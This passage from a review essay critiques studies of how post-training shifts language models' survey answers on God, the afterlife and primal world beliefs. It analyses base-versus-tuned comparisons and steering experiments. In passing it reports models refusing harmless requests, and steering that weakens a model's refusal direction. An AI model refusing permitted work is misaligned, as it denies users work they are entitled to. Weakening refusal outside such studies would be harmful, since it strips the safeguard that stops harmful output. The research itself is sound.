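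Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also argues that the thing we talk to is tied to one conversation and its memory, and is distinct from the underlying model. On this view, a PI-18 run that uses a fresh call for every item has eighteen short-lived respondents, and "the model's score" is an average over them. Marks and colleagues would instead attribute a post-trained model's answers to a single character who appears in every conversation. Both views give us a reason to expect a post-trained model's answers to be consistent with one another, but not much reason to expect this of a base model questioned one item at a time.

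Sceptics doubt that the answers express anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "believes" and "knows" make these systems seem more human than they are. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that words need the right kind of intention behind them to have meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If so, a chatbot that outputs "There is no afterlife" is not making a claim about the afterlife, though people could still learn true things from such text.

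Other philosophers are less sure that the question is settled. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have mental states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) examines models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and finds the evidence inconclusive.

Researchers can measure a shift without resolving this. They can count how often a model writes that death is the end, and users read that output whether or not it means anything in the philosopher's sense. The disagreement does affect how we should expect the model to behave. If the answers come from something like a belief, they should be fairly stable and fit with what the model does elsewhere. If they are only text that tends to follow survey questions, there is less reason to expect either.

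### Repeated and open questions

The PI-18 gives stable scores. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that released models' scores varied less between runs than between models, and that paraphrasing the items changed scores by only 0.15 points on average. The scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise. But a response bias can be as stable as a trait. Five of the 56 models in the personality comparison gave the same number to every question, which made their scores perfectly stable but uninformative. Stability is also an unsuitable test for base models, because a good imitation of many writers should produce varied answers.

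Comparing closed questions with open ones is more informative. Suppose a model agrees that "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." In a separate conversation, the researcher asks what we should make of a recent earthquake and classifies the position the reply takes. If the model calls the earthquake a meaningless accident, we can infer little about its other answers from its choice on the questionnaire. The worldview survey already collects a short written reason with every choice, but a reason given straight after a choice will tend to fit it, so a separate conversation is a better test.

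Open questions can also reveal whether a scale is measuring something unrelated to religion. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires and finds that the models differ mainly along one dimension. Scores on that dimension are associated with items about having an inner life and with social desirability. If post-training teaches a model to deny having feelings, its scores could fall on many scales at once, including a religious scale with items about feeling God's presence, even if its answers about whether God exists stayed the same.

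### Roles and conversations

A settled position should also stay the same when the model is given a different, irrelevant role. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt telling the model it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

The sentences barely moved the PI-18 scores. "AI agent" and "philosopher" had no effect on any of the four scales, and the two tax roles had small effects. In the tax evader role, the models rated the world as less good and less safe, but somewhat more alive. On the worldview survey, the same sentences moved many positions, and the tax evader role moved the most. The models leaned more towards a spiritual dimension of reality in the philosopher role, towards hierarchical authority in the tax accountant role, and towards putting human interests ahead of nature's in both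 tax roles.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that primal beliefs behave more like stable dispositions, while worldview answers depend more on the role. They may be right, but the answer formats could explain part of the difference. Many worldview questions offer only two options, such as spiritualism and materialism. If a model is close to the middle, a role that shifts it slightly can flip its answer, whereas on a six-step scale the same shift might move the answer by one step or not at all. Asking the worldview questions on a six-step scale would show how much of the difference remains.

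It is also debatable whether a model fails the test by changing its answers. An actor told to play a monk will affirm things they don't believe, and a model told to answer as a philosopher may likewise be following instructions. The test would be clearer if the prompt gave the model a job and then asked for its own view.

Conversation changed the models' answers on both the PI-18 and the worldview survey. Six released models took the PI-18 five times each and the worldview survey once each, after the same kind of 60-message dialogue that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to refuse. In these dialogues, two copies of a model started from "Hello!" and were free to discuss anything. Average scores rose on all four PI-18 scales, bringing them closer to people's, and the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. On the worldview survey, the models became less likely to favour mechanistic explanations and more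 likely to choose determinism, moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious.

In 21 of the 30 conversations, the two copies took on a religious tone without being asked to and ended up exchanging meditative or nearly wordless messages about unity and silence, a pattern Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. PI-18 scores rose on every scale after these 21 dialogues and on most scales after the other nine, so the spiritual content can't be the whole cause. The opening instructions explain some of the change, because scores rose a little when the models were given those instructions without any dialogue.

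A survey run in a fresh conversation measures only a model's initial answers, and a user who has spent an hour talking to it about death may get different ones. To test whether the gap between two matched models' answers depends on starting fresh, a researcher could put the same few pages of text before the questions for both. If the gap persists, it is less likely to be limited to fresh conversations.

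### Prediction of conduct

The functional definition depends on whether a model's answers predict its other behavior, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared changes in worldview with changes in how safely models responded to harmful requests. Moral relativism had the strongest correlation, at 0.66. But they selected it as one of the three strongest correlations among 39 without correcting for the selection, and the same shift also correlated with refusing harmless requests (0.53). A prompt that makes a model more guarded in general could produce both correlations.

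Work on other traits gives little reason to be confident that models' answers match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that models' behaviour differs from their descriptions of themselves. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study of human scales for sexism, racism and morality, which found that models' rankings on the scales did not match their rankings on related tasks.

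The studies of conversion advice and of unprompted mentions of religion already measure how released models behave. A researcher could check whether the models that score lowest on belief in God also leave religion out of their advice. Comparing a matched pair requires a task that both models can do, such as finishing a letter of condolence. The researcher could write the first lines of a letter to a friend whose mother has just died, then count how many of each model's endings treat a reunion after death as real. The first lines shouldn't reveal what the friend believes, because a considerate writer would adapt to the friend's beliefs whatever their own view.

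Sühr and colleagues borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's principle that a good test puts a theory at serious risk of being refuted. The model's letters would provide such a test if the researcher wrote down the prediction first. If a model's afterlife score falls after post-training, its letters should promise reunions after death less often. If the letters promise reunions just as often as before, the survey has probably measured how the assistant fills in questionnaires.

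## Base and post-trained models compared on the same survey

Lopez-Sola and colleagues made the main before-and-after comparison on anything close to metaphysics. They gave the PI-18 to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Its items cover whether the world is good, safe and full of purpose, but not whether there is a God or an afterlife. Kim and colleagues asked about God, but surveyed only post-trained models. They used the base version of Llama 3 8B only to study how training changed the model's internal representations.

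### Llama 3.1 70B before and after

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared average scores from 20 runs of the base model and 10 runs of the post-trained model with the human range, shown in their charts as one standard deviation either side of the human mean. The base model scored within that range on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below it on Enticing. The post-trained model scored below the range on Good, Safe and Alive, and significantly lower than the base model on all three. The two models didn't differ significantly on Enticing.

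Testing four scales raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers applied Holm's correction to their permutation tests. It multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. The three differences were still significant at the 0.001 level. The base model's scores also varied more and came from more runs, which together tend to make such a test too cautious. So there is little doubt that the two models answer differently under these conditions.

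The finding of no difference on Enticing is less certain. If the base model's answers were as noisy as random ones, its average over 20 runs would have a standard error of about 0.14, and a real shift of 0.3 points could easily have been missed.

The post-trained Llama scored close to the eight released models. All eight scored higher on Enticing than on any other scale, and they differed less from each other than people do. Claude Opus 5 stood out with scores close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest on Alive, Grok 4.3 on Enticing, and GPT-4.1 nano on Good and Safe. Because models from six companies differ from people in the same direction, Lopez-Sola and colleagues think the cause is how current models are built. They suspect post-training in particular, based on the comparison between the base and post-trained Llama.

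### Scores without an outlook

This argument holds only if the base model had a more positive outlook, and a score within the human range doesn't establish that. The paper plots the base model's averages but doesn't give the numbers, so we know mainly which side of each boundary they fall on. The table shows what some purely mechanical respondents would score.

| | Good | Safe | Enticing | Alive |
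|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3.35 | 2.88 | 3.83 | 3.01 |
| Human range | 2.62–4.08 | 1.97–3.79 | 3.06–4.60 | 1.86–4.16 |
| Random answers | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Always "agree" | 2.60 or 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.40 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 2.67 or 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 4.00 |
| Base Llama, as reported | within range | within range | just below | within range |

(Two of the Good scores depend on which two Alive items the scale includes.)

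A random respondent would be within the human range on Safe and Alive, and only 0.12 points below it on Good. Over 20 runs, its average on Good would have a standard error of

$$\frac{1.71}{\sqrt{15 \times 20}} \approx 0.10$$

where 1.71 is the standard deviation of a random answer on a scale from 0 to 5. It would therefore land inside the range on Good about one time in nine. The boundary itself is also approximate, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues had to work out the human standard deviations from other published statistics. If the true figure for Good were 0.85 instead of 0.73, random answers would fall inside the range.

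On Enticing, a random respondent would score 0.56 points below the range, or nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. That seems too far to call "just below", so purely random answering is not a very good explanation.

A respondent that always answers "strongly agree" does better, because it reproduces the whole reported pattern. Its scores are within the range on Good, Safe and Alive, and 0.2 points below it on Enticing. "Strongly agree" is also the first of the six phrases in the instructions. The researchers reshuffled the options in their worldview survey but used the same instructions for every PI-18 item, so a model that favours the first option would have agreed with nearly everything.

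The base model can't have done this every time, since its answers varied between runs. But a model that answered "strongly agree" half the time and at random otherwise would score 2.50 on Safe, 2.68 on Enticing, 3.25 on Alive and either 2.58 or 2.75 on Good, which is close to the same pattern. The published results therefore fit both a base model with no outlook and one whose outlook is about as positive as people's.

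*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides some evidence against the first possibility. It tested the same two Llama models on the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including their age, country, religious identity and general values, and asked the model to answer as that person. The base model matched the respondent's answer 50.3% of the time and the post-trained model 50.7%. Both did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer to each question, which would match 52.6% of the time. But random choice among four options would match only 25% of the time, so the base model was clearly not picking at random. The PI-18 prompt included no description of a respondent, so the base model may have answered less sensibly there.

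Lopez-Sola and colleagues could probably settle this with the replies they already have, by scoring the ordinary and reverse-worded Safe items separately. A base model with a positive outlook would disagree that "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place", while one that tends to agree with any statement would accept it. The variation between runs would also help, because random answers would give the Safe score a standard deviation of about 0.7.

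The post-trained model's low score on Safe is more informative. The model scored below 1.97, and neither random answers nor any single repeated answer can move that scale away from 2.5. We can therefore be fairly confident that the model describes the world as dangerous, but much less confident that post-training replaced a more positive view.

The paraphrase test doesn't help much with this. Across the eight released models and four scales, average scores on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.99. That correlation is partly due to differences between the scales, since a model that scores higher on Enticing than on Alive with one wording will probably do so with the other. The average difference of 0.15 points between wordings is better evidence that wording matters little for these models. But the base model didn't take the reworded version, and the reworded items were scored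 in the same direction as the originals, so a habit of agreeing would have affected both versions equally.

### The harmlessness explanation

Meta's post-training included safety training, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that this may have led the model to describe the world as worse and more dangerous, if it learned to look for possible harm in all sorts of requests. They offer this as one possibility and note that a single pair of models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

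If this explanation is right, models with more harmlessness training should tend to have a darker outlook. We can check this roughly because the same eight models received 300 harmful requests, such as one for a fake brochure promoting herbal teas as a cure for tuberculosis. The two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely nearly every time, and the other five did so in 36 to 72% of cases. Claude Opus 5 was among the safest models and had one of the most positive outlooks, while GPT-4.1 nano, which scored lowest on Good and Safe, was in the less safe group. The explanation predicts the opposite, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to refute it.

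The evidence from prompts is also mixed. In the tax evader role, models refused more requests, including harmless ones, and their scores on Good and Safe fell slightly. The contemplative text also made responses safer, but it raised scores on Safe and Alive and barely increased refusals of harmless requests. Perhaps training a model to refuse makes its answers about the world more negative, while other ways of making it harmless don't. This is only a guess, since these results come from prompting rather than training.

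The explanation fits Alive least well. Someone can believe both that the world is dangerous and that everything happens for a reason, as many religious people do. If the drop on Alive is real, it may have a separate cause, such as training that teaches a model to describe itself as a program.

### Scores by religious group in 2023

Researchers had compared base and tuned models by religion before, though less directly. Santurkar and colleagues measured how close each model's answers to Pew questions came to those of 60 groups of Americans, including twelve religious categories. For a question with $N$ options, and a Wasserstein distance $W$ between the model's answers and the group's, the score is

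$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

which they averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 means identical answers. These are the three closest comparisons of a model before and after tuning:

| Model | Protestants | Atheists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.787 | 0.759 | +0.028 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.712 | 0.706 | +0.006 |
| ada | 0.820 | 0.784 | +0.036 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.687 | +0.020 |
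| j1-grande | 0.811 | 0.772 | +0.039 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.797 | 0.770 | +0.027 |

All three tuned models were further from both groups than their base models were, and the distance from Protestants grew slightly more. For davinci, the difference between its distances from the two groups shrank by only 0.022, about 7% of one step on a four-option question.

Attendance at services is probably a better guide to devotion than affiliation, and the change measured by attendance was even smaller. The model davinci was 0.002 closer to people who attend more than once a week than to people who never attend, while text-davinci-001 was 0.004 closer to people who never attend.

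The order of the answer options mattered more than any of this. Closeness to Protestants fell by 0.075 between davinci and text-davinci-001 with the options in their original order, and by 0.138 when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled them.

These scores also measure very little about belief in God, because only about a dozen of the 1,498 questions concern religion. The published example is about whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organised religion. Most of the other questions are about subjects such as guns, privacy, gender and the economy, so a model could move closer to atheists by changing its answers on gun control. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives, even though their answers overall leaned liberal.

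OpenAI's models are not clean matched pairs either. text-davinci-003, which was closer to atheists than to Protestants by 0.019, is a poor match for davinci because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, and then improved it to make text-davinci-003. text-davinci-001 is a better match for davinci, though OpenAI published few details about either. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that AI21's j1-grande, supposedly a base model, may have had some instruction tuning.

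Even with clean pairs, random answering could produce this pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues pointed out that a program answering this survey at random would also look closest to Protestants and Roman Catholics. If tuning makes a model answer less randomly, the model could lose some of its closeness to Protestants without any change of opinion.

### Narrower answers after post-training

A year later, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several base models with their post-trained versions on 741 questions from international surveys about global issues. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

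$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaging first keeps the result finite. They also measured entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers spread out.

Nearly all the base models were closer to people's answers than their post-trained versions were. The table shows four pairs, compared with Americans:

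| Pair | Distance: base | Distance: post-trained | Entropy: base | Entropy: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99, so the base models were more varied than people and the post-trained models less varied.

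To find out how much of the closeness came from variety alone, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's probabilities among the options. If a model had given "satisfied" 60% and "dissatisfied" 40%, the shuffled version might give them 40% and 60%. Shuffling keeps the entropy the same, but which option gets which probability no longer depends on the question.

| Pair | Distance after shuffling: base | Distance after shuffling: post-trained |
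|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Shuffling moved every model further from people, so all of them had put some of their probability on the answers people prefer. But the gap between base and post-trained models hardly changed, and for Llama 2 13B and Gemma it was 0.16 both before and after. In these four pairs, the base models' advantage seems to come almost entirely from spreading their answers more widely, not from predicting better which answers people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues conclude only that entropy accounts for some of the similarity, but their numbers support this stronger reading.

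Llama 3.1 70B shows the same narrowing. For each question and country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of the respondents' answers. The average ratio was 1.22 for the base model and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the base model's answers varied more than people's and the post-trained model's varied less. The base model was also slightly closer to people's overall distribution (a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 versus 0.60), but the margins of error overlap considerably. These scores exclude the survey's questions about the importance of God and of religion, which Ziaei had set aside for training other models.

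Post-training can change a model's most likely answer as well as narrow its range of answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each person's next response in transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models did better in almost every comparison. Post-trained models also picked the right response less often, which wouldn't have happened if post-training had only made predictions more extreme, because the most likely response would have stayed the same. The average effect was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

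How closely a model's answers match people's also depends on the survey. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B all gave answers much closer to people's on the World Values Survey than on two other surveys, so these results may not carry over to questions about God.

Narrowing alone can also lower an average score. Suppose a base model's answers to "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose" average 2.6, but its most common answer is "slightly disagree", which scores 2. If post-training makes the model give that answer every time, its score falls by 0.6, even though its most common answer hasn't changed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues mention narrowing as a possible reason why the released models differ so little from each other. It could also have contributed to the drop in Llama's scores. With 20 replies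 per item from the base model, they could compare its most common answer with the post-trained model's on each of the 18 items. If the two mostly match, post-training made the answers more uniform but not bleaker.

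## Changing a trained model and asking again about God and the supernatural

In July 2026, Kim and colleagues published surveys asking three small post-trained models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) about God, life after death and the supernatural. They surveyed each model in three conditions. The baseline was the unmodified post-trained model, not a base model. In the second condition, the researchers weakened the model's learned tendency to refuse requests. In the third, they strengthened its internal representation of being conscious.

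These are the averages over the three models, with human averages where the study has them:

| | Baseline | Weakened refusal | Strengthened self-consciousness | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernatural belief (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | |
| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | |
| Life after death (−1 to +1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Mind of the model itself (0 to 10) | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | |
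| Minds of chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Minds of technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Minds of the rest of nature | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Minds of animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Minds of humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | |

On the question of life after death, the scores mean that the models gave "yes" a probability of about 14% at baseline, 47% with weakened refusal and 77% with strengthened self-consciousness. About 80% of Americans answer "yes".

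### From denying consciousness to doubting God

Developers train models not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. Kim and colleagues argue that this training has a side effect, roughly as follows:

1. Safety training teaches a model to deny that it has a mind.
2. The model represents its own mind and other minds in related ways, so the denial spreads to animals, oceans and machines.
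3. Belief in gods and spirits is partly belief in unseen minds, so it falls too.

Winnie Street, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* that "these attributions are interconnected" in the model.

Studies of people offer some evidence for the third step. Norenzayan, Gervais and Trzesniewski (2012), in *Mentalizing Deficits Constrain Belief in a Personal God*, argue that because believers treat gods as beings with thoughts and intentions, people who have more trouble reasoning about minds should find such gods less intuitive. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reviews later work in which people who see intentions in thunderstorms and earthquakes also tend to believe more in the paranormal. These are correlations about how people think about other minds, and they give no reason to expect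 that someone who denied being conscious would also stop believing in God.

For the first two steps, Kim and colleagues studied the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, the only model whose base version they examined. They represented each contrast, such as refusing a harmful request versus complying with it, as a direction in that activity and measured the angles between directions. Two directions at 90° are unrelated, and two at a larger angle are partly opposed.

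| Angle between refusing and... | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| attributing minds to non-human things | 100° | 110° |
| claiming to be conscious | 94° | 100° |
| reasoning correctly about what people think | 86° | 86° |

They conclude that post-training led the model to represent attributing a mind to something as if it were complying with a harmful request. In a placebo test, they kept the subjects but replaced the mental qualities with physical ones, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness. The angle did not change significantly for the physical qualities, so mentioning robots or animals doesn't by itself explain the shift.

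This is a real before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't reach the third step because Kim and colleagues didn't measure a direction for belief in God or the supernatural. It also covers only one pair of models. The significance tests treat the model's 32 layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. The comparison also reflects all of Meta's post-training, not just safety training.

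The placebo also has a weakness, because claims about physical qualities are less doubtful than claims about mental ones. Robots obviously have some durability, while few people would say that a television set experiences emotions. If post-training made the model more reluctant to affirm doubtful claims of any kind, the angle would change for the mental qualities but not for the physical ones. Doubtful claims unrelated to minds would have made a better placebo.

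The biggest gap is that the study didn't survey any base model. The paper's title says that asserting consciousness "restores" human beliefs, which assumes that the models had those beliefs before post-training. Weakening refusal in a finished model leaves the rest of its post-training in place, so its answers may not resemble the base model's. Kim and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 8B and could have given it the survey items about the supernatural in a plain transcript.

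### Belief in God in each model

The models differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the scores at baseline, with weakened refusal and with strengthened self-consciousness, in that order.

| Model | "Are you conscious?" (0 to 10) | Supernatural belief (0 to 3) | Belief in God (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.34, 6.29, 7.61 | 1.73, 1.95, 2.06 | 4.13, 4.66, 4.41 |
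| Gemma 2 2B | 1.88, 7.56, 7.28 | 1.10, 1.82, 2.01 | 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00, 0.15, 5.98 | 0.78, 1.12, 2.27 | 4.55, 4.82, 5.48 |

Belief in God rises steadily only in Gemma 2 9B. It does not change in Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama it is lower with strengthened self-consciousness than with weakened refusal. A paired t-test on the three models' changes from baseline to strengthened self-consciousness gives a p-value of about 0.28, while Kim and colleagues again report one below 0.001. The p-values differ because, as they state in a table note, they did not group the repeated replies for outcomes with a single question.

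The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main text gives 4.58, 4.81 and 5.01, but a table in the supplement implies 4.50, 4.83 and 4.87. Strengthening self-consciousness raises the result by 0.20 points more than weakening refusal does according to the main text, but by 0.04 points more according to the table.

Of the two published versions of the God question, the models seem more likely to have answered the one with six options, because Gemma 2 2B scored 5 in all three conditions. On that version, 5 means believing in God despite having doubts, and the model may have chosen it every time. No single answer scores 5 on the four-option version, so the model's replies would have had to average exactly 5 in each condition. If the models did answer the six-option version, the unmodified models already leaned towards belief.

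On the GSS version of the God question, the baseline score was close to neutral (+0.03 on the scale from −1 to +1) and rose to +0.33 when refusal was weakened. The prompt for this version let the model decline by choosing the neutral option, and a model less inclined to refuse may decline this way less often. Its score could then rise even if the positions it takes when it does answer stay the same.

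### A general pull towards high answers

The result on supernatural belief is more solid, because the battery has 13 items and its average rose in every model under both changes. However, nearly everything else rose too. With strengthened self-consciousness, the models rated the minds of technology, on items such as whether a car has free will, at 6.82. That is almost as high as their rating for humans and five points above the rating people gave technology.

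The scores also moved closer together. At baseline, the ratings for the six kinds of mind ranged from 1.88 to 7.00. With strengthened self-consciousness, they ranged from 6.82 to 7.54. The supernatural items ranged from 0.84 to 1.82 at baseline and from 2.05 to 2.16 afterwards. Both sets finished about 70% of the way up their scales.

A simple pull towards a fixed high answer would do this. Let $y$ be the baseline score, $c$ the answer that the pull favours and $w$ its strength:

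$$y' = (1 - w)\,y + w\,c$$

With $c = 7$ and $w = 0.95$, a baseline score of 1.88 becomes 6.7, while a score of 7.00 stays the same. The formula underestimates the ratings for animals by about 0.7 but is otherwise close to the observed ratings, and it requires no assumptions about consciousness or spirits.

The human answers to the supernatural battery make the problem clearer. YouGov's *38% of Britons believe that ghosts could exist* reports the share of British adults who think each of the 13 things is at least probably real. Here are five of them, with the models' average scores:

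| | Britons who believe | Baseline | Weakened refusal | Strengthened self-consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 8% | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Crystal healing | 17% | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| Ghosts | 38% | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Karma | 38% | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.15 |
| Hypnotism | 60% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

With strengthened self-consciousness, the models rated vampires as highly as hypnotism. Across all 13 items, the correlation between the share of Britons who believe and the models' scores is 0.83 at baseline, 0.84 with weakened refusal and 0.07 with strengthened self-consciousness. So strengthening self-consciousness removed almost all of the pattern the models shared with people. Weakening refusal preserved the pattern, but a milder shift towards high answers would also preserve it.

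The models' level of belief also moved away from people's. Excluding those who didn't know, Britons' answers on ghosts average about 1.19 on the models' scale. The baseline models scored 1.23, and the models with strengthened self-consciousness scored 2.06. Americans appear to be similar to Britons, since YouGov's *Most Americans say they have experienced at least one paranormal event* gives 38% for ghosts and 6% for vampires.

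The items also test the third step. If supernatural belief rose because the models attributed minds to more things, belief in ghosts should have risen more than belief in crystal healing, which doesn't require a mind in the crystal. Belief in crystal healing rose more under both changes, by 0.51 against 0.35 for ghosts with weakened refusal, and by 0.99 against 0.83 with strengthened self-consciousness.

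Kim and colleagues base their claim about human-like answers mainly on the 95 GSS questions, where the models' answers did move closer to people's. The shift was no larger for religion than for the questions overall. With strengthened self-consciousness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's answers fell by 0.83 both for religion and overall. With weakened refusal, it fell by 0.22 for religion and 0.31 overall. Many of the questions have a popular positive answer, so a model that became more inclined to give positive answers would move closer to people. Any change that spread out a model's answers could have the same effect, even if its most likely answers stayed the same.

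### Evidence against a general pull

Several results don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, that the models just preferred high numbers or the word "yes". On the life-after-death question, "yes" is option 1 and "no" is option 2, so a preference for high numbers would have lowered the score.

A tendency to agree with everything probably doesn't fully explain the results either. About a dozen of the 28 GSS questions on feelings are negative, such as "All in all, I'm inclined to feel I'm a failure". A model that agreed with all 28 would differ from most people on many of the negative ones, yet the changed model's answers on feelings moved closer to people's on average. Kim and colleagues also report that happiness, satisfaction and hope went up. A pull towards cheerful answers could explain these changes, as could more spread-out answers. Scores for each negatively worded question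 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only averages for each subject.

The reasoning tests suggest that any tendency to call statements true was not strong enough to override clear facts. Weakening refusal made no significant difference on any of four tests, including true-or-false questions about the events of a story. A model that had started to call every statement true would presumably have done worse on those questions. Strengthening self-consciousness lowered the score on them by only 0.5 percentage points.

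The other reasoning results for that condition are weaker than they look. On HI-ToM, a test of working out what characters in a story believe, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 33.7%, a statistically significant drop, although the paper's abstract says such abilities were unimpaired. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by only 2.1 points, but Kim and colleagues had chosen the strength of the change to keep MMLU within four points of its baseline, so the design ensured that any drop would be small.

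The paper's best evidence that the effect was selective is that ratings of human minds stayed flat. This is less convincing because those ratings started at 7.00, close to where everything else finished. In Gemma 2 9B, the rating for humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84, while the rating for chatbots rose from 0.83 to 7.04. The model ended up attributing slightly more mind to chatbots than to people, which is hard to describe as a human view of minds.

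Kim and colleagues used the placebo test only on the angles inside Llama. They never asked the changed models to rate non-mental qualities in a survey, so we don't know whether those ratings would also have gone up.

### Passports and driving licences

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, later followed Kim and colleagues' method for the consciousness condition with two other post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Guan asked the models about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and about plainly false non-mental ones, such as holding a passport or a driving licence.

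Both kinds of rating moved by almost the same amount. In the Qwen model, the difference in ratings between strengthening and weakening the representation was 3.5 points for mental attributes and 3.4 for the false non-mental ones, on a scale from 0 to 9. Accuracy on general knowledge didn't change. Guan explains that nearly all the examples behind the representation concern mental attributes, so it may capture a readiness to affirm *anything* about oneself. A check limited to questions about minds can't detect this.

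Guan then asked Llama 3.1 8B about events in an invented village, such as a summer fever with either a natural or a spiritual cause. Strengthening the representation raised the model's confidence in natural explanations by 22 points out of 100 and in spiritual ones by 38. The larger rise for spiritual explanations could reflect a special effect on spiritual belief, or the fact that they started near zero and had more room to rise. A third of the replies never reached a final answer, and Guan doesn't treat these runs as evidence about the cause.

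This is the most direct test of Kim and colleagues' claim so far, and I think it seriously weakens their interpretation. It doesn't refute the original results, because Guan used different models and the effect may depend on how strongly one changes them. Giving the passport question to the original three models would be an easy way to find out.

Researchers studying whether models can notice changes to their own internal activity have run into a similar problem. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) traced a model's apparent success to a shift that affected all yes-or-no questions alike. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between the rise in "yes" answers to the question of interest and the rise on factual questions whose answer is no. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions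 in Claude Opus 4.1.

The results of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) fall in between. The two models tested showed little bias towards "yes" on ordinary factual questions but answered yes far more often to absurd questions that resembled the one being studied. If Kim and colleagues' models behaved the same way, they could pass a test on the facts of a story and still affirm that vampires exist.

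### Consciousness claims without belief, and belief without consciousness claims

Even if we accept all the survey scores, they fit poorly with the idea that denying consciousness lowers belief. After its refusal was weakened, Gemma 2 9B still scored only 0.15 out of 10 for consciousness, yet its scores for belief in God and the supernatural both rose. Gemma 2 2B's consciousness score rose from 1.88 to 7.56, but its score for belief in God stayed at 5.00. Before modification, Llama scored 5.34 for consciousness, far above the other two, but had the lowest score for belief in God. Kim and colleagues say they haven't established self-attributed consciousness as the cause, and that other effects of safety training could be responsible.

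In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) analysed 4,595 conversations in which 115 models could choose their own creative prompts. Models that denied having experiences still tended to choose prompts with themes of consciousness. DeTure concludes that the denial affects the models' words more than their concepts. If so, the denial is less likely to reorganise what a model says about oceans and gods.

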